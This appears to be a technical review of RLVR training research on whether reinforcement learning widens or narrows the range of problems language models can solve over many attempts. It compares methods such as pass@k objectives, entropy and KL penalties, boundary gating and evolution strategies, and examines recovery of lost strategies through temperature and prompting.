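According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the paper on ProRL, Nvidia's 1.5-billion-parameter model, argues that most studies stop training too early, with many runs ending after a few hundred steps, before new reasoning abilities can develop. It claims that prolonged training reaches new regions of the solution space.

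ProRL periodically resets the optimiser's state and the reference model, which the KL penalty uses to measure how far the model has moved. If the current model becomes the new reference, the penalty drops back to zero and the model can keep moving. The penalty then limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it eventually moves from the base model. For the second version of ProRL, Wu and colleagues counted 48 questions gained and 175 lost, which is consistent with some real expansion but not with a net gain.

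Yao and colleagues offer a theory of why training length should matter. At first, RLVR mostly reinforces a common strategy that works fairly well, and coverage may shrink. Once that strategy dominates, a rare but better one can start to catch up, and coverage may expand.

As a made-up example, suppose the common strategy succeeds 60% of the time, the rare one 95%, and all other answers are wrong. The last column uses the exact gradient from the earlier softmax model, with a step size of 1.

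| Stage | Common strategy | Rare strategy | Other answers | Change in log ratio, rare to common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | −0.116 |
| Late | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | +0.007 |

The rare strategy becomes less likely early in training and recovers later, but about 17 times more slowly. With finite samples, the recovery may never begin, because the early decline can make the strategy too rare to sample.

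The recovery also depends on the rare strategy being better. If both strategies always succeed, they earn the same reward, and the common one keeps its advantage however long training lasts. Yao and colleagues' toy example gives the rare option a higher reward. Their theory may explain how a model eventually switches to a better method, but not how it would recover a rare one that is only equally good. Their main experiments with language models track accuracy and entropy during training but compare pass@k only at the end, so they don't show coverage falling and then recovering.

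*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order in a much larger model. They applied RLVR to a pretrained model with one trillion parameters, of which 63 billion are active at a time, and tracked pass@1024 early in training. It rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening". Their recipe replaces the reference model with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps.

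The early rise in pass@1024 may partly be due to answer format and length. The reward required an answer format that a purely pretrained model has to learn, and the limit on answer length grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during the run. Tang and colleagues describe the discovered patterns as "dormant" in the pretrained model and call its pretraining a rigid upper bound on what RLVR can achieve. If they are right, Ring-Zero mainly supports the weakest claim, that training makes existing solutions common.

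Model size affects how much ability RLVR can bring out. A trillion-parameter model reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while a 104-billion-parameter model reached 72% after 5,200.

The order in which coverage rises and falls probably differs between training runs. The DAPO run by Wu and colleagues resembles Ring-Zero's early phase on two benchmarks, where coverage rose briefly before it fell. In the string-replacement task, the largest gains came late, because the model had to become reliable at single rules before it could merge them. Longer training seems to help when the training problems keep requiring something the model can't yet do. Otherwise, it may only narrow the model's range of solutions.

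### How a net loss can hide real gains

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* followed individual problems through a standard RLVR run. Training made 38 problems solvable and 152 others unsolvable, but the benchmark average shows only the net loss of 114. The run trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows the average results on Minerva and OlympiadBench, in percentages.

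| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7 | 70.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first five epochs. The next fifteen raised pass@1 by only 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. By the end, 64% of training groups contained at least seven correct answers out of eight, up from 16% at the start.

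The paper calls this overtraining. If even one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which is already high enough that more training on the problem can't noticeably raise pass@256. By this standard, most RLVR updates are overtraining from the first epoch. Overtraining explains why the updates don't improve coverage, but interference between problems is also needed to explain why they reduce it on test problems.

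The gains and losses were measured on 976 problems from Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. The base model failed 265 of them in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, but after 20 epochs it solved only 38. By then it could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could. Gains peaked early and losses accumulated, an order closer to the one in Ring-Zero than to the one Yao and colleagues propose.

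Many of the gains could be luck. Suppose a problem's success rate never changed and the model solved it $c$ times across two tests of 256 attempts. The chance that all $c$ successes fall in the later test is

$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}$$

This is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 70 early gains, 43 are based on a single correct answer and 3 on five or more. At the end of training, 3 of the 38 gains meet the stricter standard, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. The evidence is therefore much stronger for real losses than for real gains.

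Over the whole run, the trained model solved 68 problems that the base model had failed, each at two or more consecutive checkpoints. These gains are harder to dismiss as chance, but a problem with a constant success rate of 0.3% still has a 46% chance of going unsolved in one test and a 29% chance of being solved in both of the next two. A second test of the base model would show how many such gains arise by chance. Without that test, the results suggest that ordinary RLVR makes some mathematics problems newly solvable, but probably far fewer than the raw counts indicate.

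### Training on problems the model fails

If most updates can't improve coverage, it makes sense to keep only those that might. The overtraining study restricted updates to problems with a given number of successes in eight attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

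GRPO gets no signal from a group of eight wrong answers. This experiment let the model learn from such a group by giving every wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely and spreads the freed probability over all other answers. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the correct answer 0.1% of the time. If training halves the probability of that wrong answer and the other answers gain in proportion, the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.55%. The model's pass@256 then rises from 23% to 76%, although it never sampled the correct answer in training.

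Such a gain comes from making a solution the base model could already produce more likely, so it doesn't show that RLVR found a new strategy. Some of the selected problems weren't hard at pass@256. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it fails every attempt in 66% of groups of eight, but it would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

The paper turns this idea into a method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by how much a higher success rate would be expected to raise pass@k. It starts by treating every success rate $p$ as equally likely. After $m$ successes in $n$ rollouts, the weight is the average slope of pass@k over the rates that remain plausible:

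$$u(m)=\mathbb{E}\left[k(1-p)^{k-1}\mid m,n\right]=k\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{n-m+j}{n+1+j}$$

With eight rollouts and $k=16$, the weights are 6.00, 2.09, 0.66 and 0.19 for problems with zero, one, two and three successes. The method skips problems with four or more. It also reduces the reward for correct answers to 30% of its usual weight, so that most of the training signal comes from penalties for wrong answers. The table gives pass@256 as percentages.

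| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | With gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Gating also raised first-attempt accuracy by 2.5 to 12.7 points over the base model, although GRPO did slightly better on MATH500 and AIME 2025. On OlympiadBench and Minerva, coverage ended almost exactly where it started, so gating prevented a net loss but produced no net gain. The 10-point gain on AIME represents three problems, and each method had only one run. Stopping training early achieves some of the same benefit. With the reduced reward for correct answers but no gating, pass@256 after five epochs was 77.4% on OlympiadBench and 79.4% on Minerva.

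Penalising wrong answers can't help much if the model almost never produces the correct approach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* therefore adds structured solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, the method estimates how many attempts the model needs to solve each problem. It then selects ten problems that take somewhat more than 32 attempts and ten that take slightly more than 256, and trains the model on the teacher's solutions to them. Finally, it uses GRPO to train the model on a range of problems chosen so that enough are solvable but many are still hard.

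Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Two of the three benchmarks were AIME tests with only 30 problems each, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain also can't be attributed to RLVR alone, because the teacher supplied solutions. The teacher provided only 20 examples per round, which can't have covered more than a tiny part of the training set, but a few examples may be all a model needs to start using an approach, as Ma and Anand found for combining operations. RLVR can then make that approach reliable.

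## Which training methods keep rare solutions?

Several training methods produce models that solve more problems than GRPO-trained models when given many attempts, but these models are usually less accurate on the first attempt. The evidence that training preserves what the base model could solve is strongest for evolution strategies, which try random changes to the model's parameters and follow the ones that help. Among modifications of GRPO, a penalty that evens out the probabilities of correct answers did best in the broadest comparison, but only by a few dozen problems at most.

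### Training for pass@k directly

Ordinary RLVR maximises $p$, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. The obvious alternative is to maximise pass@k itself. By the chain rule, its gradient on one problem is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the slope of pass@k:

$$\nabla\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

The two objectives therefore point in the same direction on any single problem but weight problems differently. At $k=8$, the factor is 6.9 for a problem with $p=0.02$ and 0.66 for one with $p=0.30$, so the harder problem gets about ten times the weight.

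Real training has to estimate this factor from a group of rollouts. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) weights each correct rollout by the estimated chance that $k-1$ other attempts would all fail. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) sets this weight to zero when fewer than $k-1$ rollouts are wrong, because any $k$ of them would then include a correct one. With $N$ rollouts, of which $N^-$ are wrong, the weight is

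$$\binom{N^-}{k-1}\Big/\binom{N-1}{k-1}$$

In a group of eight with $k=4$, the weight is 1 if one answer is correct, 0.57 if two are, 0.11 if four are, and zero if six or more are. If $k$ equals the group size, only groups with exactly one correct answer get weight, which wastes most of the rollouts. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) therefore provides low-variance estimators for any $k$ up to the group size. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) covers graded rewards, where the best of $k$ scores counts, and adjusts the estimator so that the advantages average to zero.

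These methods can lower accuracy on the first attempt (pass@1). *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calculates the advantage with a formula, which avoids extra rollouts. Lochab and colleagues tested this method on three models and found that average pass@1 was 4.7 to 6.7 points lower than with GRPO, while pass@64 was 0.2 to 3.1 points higher. Lowering $k$ during training may reduce the loss in pass@1. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* reports that this raised both pass@1 and pass@k.

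Barakat and colleagues attribute the drop in pass@1 under pass@k training to interference between problems. Suppose there are two problems, with success rates $p=0.30$ and $p=0.02$. Training on the easy problem raises its success rate by 1 small unit and lowers the hard problem's by 0.4. Training on the hard problem raises its success rate by 0.25 and lowers the easy problem's by 0.4. Ordinary training weights the problems equally, so the easy one gains 0.6 and the hard one loses 0.15. The pass@8 weights favor the hard problem, so the easy one loses 2.1 and the hard one gains 1.5. Average pass@1 then falls while average pass@8 rises, even though raising pass@1 on any single problem also raises pass@8 on that problem.

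A related method, focal scaling, shrinks the updates on problems with high success rates. In tests by Lochab and colleagues, it lowered pass@1 by 0.7 to 2.7 points and raised pass@64 by 1.5 to 3.2 points, a better tradeoff than Pass@k Training.

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. On each problem, its gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary training gradient and differs only by a weight that depends on $p$, the probability that a sampled answer is correct. When $p$ is near zero, the weight is large, but a group of samples usually contains no correct answer, so the estimated gradient is zero. When $p$ is near 1, the weight approaches zero.

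The point about missing correct answers is right but applies equally to ordinary RLVR. The vanishing weight on easy problems is arguably an advantage, because rare solutions lose probability mainly during updates on nearly solved problems. The claim about directions holds only for single problems, since the average directions can conflict, as in the two-problem example.

### Changing how much each answer counts

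Lochab and colleagues leave the weights of problems alone and change how each group's correct answers share the reward. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization, maximises

$$\log Z-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of correct answers, $q$ is how the model divides that probability among them, $u$ is an even division, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a group contains $n$ correct answers, answer $i$ gets this share of the total push:

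$$w_i=\frac{1-\tau}{n}+\tau\,\frac{1/q_i}{\sum_j 1/q_j}$$

Suppose three correct answers have relative probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $\tau=0.5$. GRPO gives each answer a third of the total reinforcement. The penalty changes the shares to 22%, 28% and 50%, so the rarest answer gets the most.

If a group has only one correct answer, its share is 100% whatever $\tau$ is, and the update is the same as in GRPO. The penalty therefore doesn't directly help with a problem whose only correct solution is rare, but it can help indirectly by reducing concentration on other problems, since the model uses the same parameters for them.

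The formula also uses the probabilities of complete texts. Wording alone can make one long answer many orders of magnitude less probable than another. The less probable answer then receives nearly all of the second term, even though it may use a common strategy in unusual words.

Lochab and colleagues trained two distilled models and the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on about 10,000 competition problems. Compared with GRPO, the penalty raised average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Average pass@1 fell by 2.0 points in the smallest model and barely changed in the other two. The share of a correct answer's equations that appeared in no other correct answer to the same problem rose from 18.2% to 21.5%, which suggests some real variety in the solution steps.

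He and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler correction that gives unlikely correct answers a larger reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest learning mainly from wrong answers instead. In the earlier softmax model, where each answer has its own score, rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones have the same average effect but different sampling noise. Suppose two correct solutions each have a probability of 0.05. Rewarding one when it is sampled raises its score by $0.95\,\eta$ and lowers the other's by $0.05\,\eta$. Penalising a sampled wrong answer raises both scores by $0.05\,\eta$, so neither gains an advantage by chance.

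This may explain why boundary gating, which relies mostly on penalties, preserved coverage. But penalties alone aren't enough, since the models that YSS and colleagues trained only on penalties eventually deteriorated.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Rebellious Student*, change the weights of individual tokens within correct answers. They run the model twice on each answer. The "student" sees only the problem, and the "teacher" is the same model with a correct solution in its prompt. Tokens that the student found more likely than the teacher did get a larger reward, on the grounds that they mark places where the model succeeded in its own way. For a correct answer, the advantage $A$ of token $t$ becomes

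$$A\left[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{P_{\text{student}}(t)}{P_{\text{teacher}}(t)}\right)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength and the clip limits how far the ratio can move from 1. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher 0.05, the ratio is 4. With an upper limit of 2 and $\lambda=0.5$, the token counts 1.5 times as much as usual.

On Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 27.7% before training, 35.2% after GRPO and 39.4% with this method. Pass@16 was 50.3%, 55.4% and 65.5%, respectively. The change therefore improved both first-attempt accuracy and pass@16. At positions where training had substantially changed the next-token distribution, this method raised a token with a base-model probability below 0.1% to most likely over ten times as often as GRPO did. Unlikely tokens don't necessarily mean unlikely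 strategies, though, and four of the six benchmarks have only about 30 problems each. The change had to be restricted to correct answers, because training collapsed after about 40 steps when Kim and colleagues applied it to wrong ones too.

### Entropy bonuses and looser clipping

An entropy bonus adds $\tau H(\pi)$ to the expected reward, where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the distribution over complete answers. The optimal policy gives every correct answer the same probability, which is $e^{1/\tau}$ times that of each wrong answer. Wrong answers therefore keep some probability at any $\tau$ above zero. Lochab and colleagues state that a small enough bonus makes it exactly optimal to split all the probability evenly among correct answers, but this holds only in the limit as $\tau$ approaches zero.

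That remainder matters because there are so many wrong answers. If they outnumber correct ones by a million to one, the optimal policy answers correctly 99.8% of the time at $\tau=0.05$ but only about 2% of the time at $\tau=0.1$. A bonus strong enough to protect rare solutions may therefore mostly encourage mistakes. Training software usually applies the bonus to next-token entropy, which also rewards varied wording.

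Entropy bonuses have had uneven results. In Lochab and colleagues' tests, adding an entropy term to the objective raised average pass@64 by 0.2 to 2.0 points over GRPO, but the share of distinctive equations fell from 18.2% to 15.4%. Adding the bonus to the advantages instead raised pass@64 by 0.7 to 4.0 points but lowered pass@1 by 1.0 to 2.0. Kim and colleagues found that a model trained with an entropy bonus performed much like GRPO on two AIME tests at up to 256 attempts, and slightly worse with few attempts.

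Another method is to loosen clipping, which limits how much each training step raises a token's probability. A standard setting removes the incentive to raise it by more than 20% in one step, so a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise almost to certainty. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%, which lets the rare token reach 1.28%. This helps unlikely tokens only when a correct answer contains them, and DAPO still lost coverage on four of six benchmarks in the controlled comparison by Wu and colleagues.

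### KL penalties and distribution matching

Results on the KL penalty seem to conflict. Yue and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 made pass@128 much lower. In Zhou's experiment, a penalty on every problem raised pass@256 by about 2 points and lowered pass@1 by about 1 point. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty can stabilise asynchronous training, in which the rollouts come from an older copy of the model.

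Zhou and Yue et al. both trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, so the starting model and data don't explain why their results disagree. The strength of the penalty might explain it. In the softmax model, the reward pushes on a correct solution in proportion to the failure rate, while the penalty pushes in proportion to $\beta$. At $\beta=0.001$, the reward dominates until the model solves the problem about 99% of the time. A penalty this weak can hardly help, but that doesn't explain why coverage fell. Zhou's improvement comes from a single run.

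The choice of estimate for the KL divergence also matters. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with two common estimates: the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's, and a less noisy version.

| Estimate | Where it enters | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
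| Less noisy version | Reward | Biased | Collapse |
| Less noisy version | Loss, as in GRPO | Biased | Stable |

The correct gradient also gave better accuracy on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Shah and colleagues used coefficients of 0.05 to 1 for the log-ratio in the loss, at least 50 times the value in the experiment by Yue and colleagues. Shah and colleagues measured average accuracy, so their results show which penalties train well but not which ones preserve coverage.

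Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found a tradeoff between variety and accuracy in a small controlled experiment. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, they trained a one-layer transformer to find paths between pairs of points in a 100-point network, where many routes can be correct. Ordinary policy-gradient training kept reducing the variety of the model's paths even after accuracy on the training pairs reached 100%. Adding a KL penalty preserved variety but reduced accuracy.

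Q-learning avoided this tradeoff. It trains the model to predict the reward each possible next step can lead to, so two steps that both lead to the target should get equal values. But the method needed rewards for individual steps. In the path task, software can check whether two points are connected, but few mathematics problems come with a similar check for each line.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a term that matches the model's preferences within a group to a target distribution. For answer $i$ with reward $r_i$, the target $t_i$ is proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$. The model's preference $q_i$ is proportional to the exponential of the answer's average log-probability per token. The added loss is

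$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(t_i-q_i)^2$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the targets are 44% for each of two correct answers and 6% for each of two wrong ones. If the model's preferences are 60% and 20% for the correct answers and 10% for each wrong one, the term pushes the 20% answer up and the 60% answer down.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens prevents long answers from having tiny preferences, but it also hides large differences in probability. If two 1,000-token answers have average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.5, their preferences differ by a factor of only 1.2, while their actual probabilities differ by a factor of $e^{200}$. The term can therefore be nearly satisfied even when one answer is practically impossible to sample.

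Li and colleagues tested the method on optimisation problems such as route planning, which have many valid solutions but few good ones. The quality score rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% with the method on text problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual ones. Mathematics scores improved by 2.0%. These gains are in answer quality and, like the results of Shah and colleagues, provide little evidence about success over hundreds of attempts.

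### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies don't reinforce sampled answers at all. The algorithm makes $N$ copies of the model, adds small random changes $\epsilon_n$ to each copy's parameters, and scores every copy on a set of problems. It then moves the original parameters $\theta$ towards the changes that scored well:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat r_n\,\epsilon_n$$

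Here $\hat r_n$ is the copy's score relative to the other copies, and $\alpha$ is the step size. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies (ES) with GRPO using equal compute, with 32 copies for ES and eight rollouts per problem for GRPO. They trained the first three models in the table on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks. They trained the last model on harder mathematics and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The figures are average percentages.

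| Starting model | Pass@1: base | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: base | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

Evolution strategies had the highest pass@32 on all four models but improved pass@1 less than GRPO did. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they even lowered pass@1 slightly. Two of the six tasks are multiple choice, where random guessing would almost certainly succeed within 32 attempts. Without those two tasks, evolution strategies still beat the base models by 0.4 to 1.4 points at pass@32, so their small advantage doesn't depend on guessing.

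It is unclear why the method preserves coverage. Ba and colleagues show that drawing one answer from each of several models is at least as likely to produce a correct answer as drawing the same number from one model with the same average success rate. For example, if one model solves a problem 20% of the time and another never does, one attempt from each succeeds 20% of the time, while two attempts from a single model that solves it 10% of the time succeed 19% of the time. But training ends with a single model, which keeps this advantage only under further conditions.

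The objective alone can't fully explain why evolution strategies keep more rare solutions than GRPO. When the random changes to the parameters are very small, the average update points in the same direction as an exact policy gradient, which favours common solutions. The changes in actual training are larger, and the noise is also different. Each changed copy of the model gets one score for many answers, so a lucky sample of one correct solution doesn't directly raise that solution's probability. The models trained with evolution strategies also ended more than 40 times as far from their starting parameters as the GRPO models, so distance in parameters is a poor measure of how much a model has lost.

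Training with evolution strategies and then GRPO may reduce the trade-off between accuracy on the first attempt and accuracy over many attempts. On the distilled model, this sequence reached 52.3% on the first attempt, nearly matching GRPO alone, and 79.2% within 32 attempts (pass@32), beating either method alone. On Llama, however, it had a lower pass@32 than GRPO alone.

### Hints, supplied solutions and early stopping

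Some methods help the model reach a correct answer during training. If it solves a problem 0.1% of the time, 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. A hint that raises the success rate to 20% reduces that share to 17%. *POPE* (2026) uses extra information this way to guide exploration on hard problems. The gain is useful only if it carries over to the same problems without hints. Solutions from a teacher can help more than hints, as in curriculum training and distillation.

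A model's own occasional successes can also be training data. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, sampled eight answers per problem and fine-tuned on problems that the model failed at first but solved within the eight. Accuracy on LogiQA 2.0, a test of logical reasoning, rose from 50.3% to 62.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on an equal number of solved problems chosen at random gave 60.3%. Problems that took more attempts to solve added no net gain. Because the questions are multiple choice, many of these successes may have been guesses, which would explain why reinforcing them didn't help.

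Early stopping needs no new algorithm. In the overtraining study, it would have prevented about half of the loss in coverage, with almost no drop in first-attempt accuracy.

### Which gains are new coverage?

Lochab and colleagues made the fairest comparison of changes to GRPO, training each model on the same data with every method. The table gives average percentages over five mathematics benchmarks, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@64 after it. "Covariance-based KL" is one of Cui and colleagues' methods for restricting updates that reduce entropy.

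| Method | Distilled 1.5B | Distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| Pass@k Training | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 |
| Focal scaling | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 |
| Uniformity penalty | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |
| Entropy in the objective | 41.6 / 75.0 | 48.0 / 81.7 | 31.4 / 69.0 |
| Entropy bonus on advantages | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 |
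| Covariance-based KL | 41.1 / 74.0 | 48.8 / 81.7 | 31.6 / 70.3 |

These averages give a 30-problem AIME test the same weight as the 675-problem OlympiadBench. Judging from the percentages, the five benchmarks have 1,318 problems in total, and the three models solved 17, 13 and 26 more of them when trained with the uniformity penalty than with GRPO. That is a gain of 1 to 2 percentage points, less than half the gain in the averages. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved one more problem with the entropy bonus on advantages than with the uniformity penalty.

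The comparison also omits the base models, so the scores can't show whether the methods added new solutions or kept ones that GRPO lost. Kim and colleagues include the base models, but only up to 16 attempts on most benchmarks, and base models often catch up with trained ones when given more attempts.

In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) compare evolution strategies with reinforcement learning. They trained models with up to 32 billion parameters and tested them with up to 128 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but evolution strategies usually caught up by the second, and the base models never overtook the models trained with evolution strategies. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they also counted the problems that the evolution strategies model and the reinforcement learning model, Oat-Zero-7B, each gained and lost relative to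 the base model.

| Benchmark | ES gained | ES lost | Oat-Zero gained | Oat-Zero lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

Compared with the base model, evolution strategies gained 84 problems and lost 24, while Oat-Zero gained 52 and lost 106. Evolution strategies lost 82 fewer problems than Oat-Zero and gained 32 more, so most of the difference between them comes from keeping problems the base model already solved. Chance alone would almost never produce a split as uneven as 84 to 24, so the net gain from evolution strategies is probably real, though part of it may come from learning the answer format.

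Oat-Zero is another group's released model, so differences in training could also affect the comparison. A GRPO run stopped at the same first-attempt accuracy as evolution strategies would be a better control. Drawing more samples from Oat-Zero would probably recover few of the problems it lost, because on more than a quarter of them it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time.

Among the other methods, boundary gating mostly preserved old coverage, while curriculum training added to it with help from a teacher's solutions. Per-problem anchoring seems to preserve some coverage and add some, if Zhou's figures are right. To count gained and lost problems the same way for the uniformity penalty, the only further data needed would be at least 64 attempts from each untrained model.

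## Can a lost strategy be recovered, and which model should capability tests use?

A strategy that disappears during fine-tuning often seems recoverable, at least for a while. Raising the sampling temperature recovers little, but changing the prompt, averaging weights and fine-tuning briefly have all brought back solutions or abilities. Few of those experiments used models trained with RLVR. A test that samples only the final model with its default settings can therefore underestimate what someone with the weights could get from the model.

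### Erased or only unlikely?

Retraining can help show whether a strategy was erased or only became very improbable, because a network that still holds a skill in some form should relearn it faster than a new network learns it. Sampling can't distinguish the two cases, because the strategy doesn't appear in the samples in either one.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) applies this test to networks that generate strings from an artificial grammar. After fine-tuning suppressed some of the grammar's rules, the networks trained on the original grammar again until they used those rules at a set rate. At three levels of the grammar, networks that had undergone fairly short fine-tuning relearned the rules much faster than untrained networks learned them, but this advantage disappeared after long fine-tuning. Relearning time kept growing with the length of fine-tuning,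 so no rule was erased at a single moment.

Models can regain whole skills with little help. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), models that had lost their mathematical ability regained it after brief training on chat responses from non-mathematical sources, which could hardly have taught them mathematics. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes settings where the same fine-tuning first hides old facts and later restores them, without any old examples. These results concern facts and whole skills, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model can recover a rare solution strategy.

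### Higher temperature

Sampling at temperature $T$ makes each token's probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its probability at $T=1$. Suppose a rare strategy begins with a token that the model picks 0.1% of the time, followed by 500 tokens that it gets right 99.9% of the time each. At $T=1$, the complete solution appears in 0.06% of attempts. At $T=1.5$, the first token is ten times as likely, but each later token is right only 99.0% of the time, so the complete solution appears in only 0.007% of attempts.

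Tests on trained models are consistent with this. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled a GRPO-trained version of Qwen3-4B-Base at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The original setting, 0.6, gave the highest pass@256. Yue and colleagues also found that a higher temperature didn't close the gap at large $k$. Outside mathematics, *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested two models fine-tuned on survey answers, which had lost much of the variation between human respondents. Temperatures up to 1.0 changed individual answers but barely restored the overall spread.

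Temperature also never changes which token is most likely. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) compares adjusting temperature with injecting random vectors into the model's input, which does change the ranking of tokens. With 16 attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model solved 7 at the best temperature setting and 11 with random vectors. The result is promising, but a difference of four problems could be luck.

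Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) provide the strongest evidence in favour of varying the temperature, in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They drew 1,024 answers per question from four Qwen3 models at each of 12 temperatures. With the answers from all 12 temperatures combined, the models solved 7.3 percentage points more of the questions, on average over five benchmarks, than with the answers from temperature 0.6 alone.

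Most of that comparison gives the mixed temperatures 12 times as many attempts as the single temperature. In a fairer check on AIME 2025, sampling 13,312 answers from one model at a single temperature found no further solutions with valid reasoning, while mixing temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems. The example of a temperature-dependent problem is also weak. The model solved it twice in 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and never at 0.9, but if the success rate were the same at both settings, both successes would fall at 0.7 a quarter of the time.

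Some of the missing coverage comes from repeated answers. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a small Gemma model could solve at most 57% of GSM8K problems in two attempts with standard sampling, while submitting its two most probable distinct answers would solve 76%. The correct answers were fairly probable, but the model kept producing the same wrong ones.

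### Different prompts

Base models can be very sensitive to how an answer begins. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) made Qwen3-14B-Base start its answers with "Alright,". On AIME 2024, success on the first attempt rose from 10.1% to 30.0%, and success within 16 attempts from 37.9% to 61.5%. On HumanEval's programming problems, the same opening lowered first-attempt success from 86.3% to 82.6%.

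The effect was smaller in the 4-billion-parameter model that Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the model to start its response with "Alright" raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from GRPO, and pass@16 from 30% to 35%. Their GRPO model had learned to start with that word without being forced. Comparing a base model with a trained one can therefore confuse a loss or gain of ability with a habit that one word in the prompt would produce.

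A prompt can also specify which method to use. In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) grouped Qwen2.5 models' answers by their internal representations and found seven candidate strategies, five of which the models reliably used when instructed to. When every answer in an initial group was wrong, further attempts using the best alternative strategy solved more problems than further ordinary sampling. Some of that advantage may come from picking the best of several alternatives, but the result suggests that repeated failures can reflect a poor choice of method.

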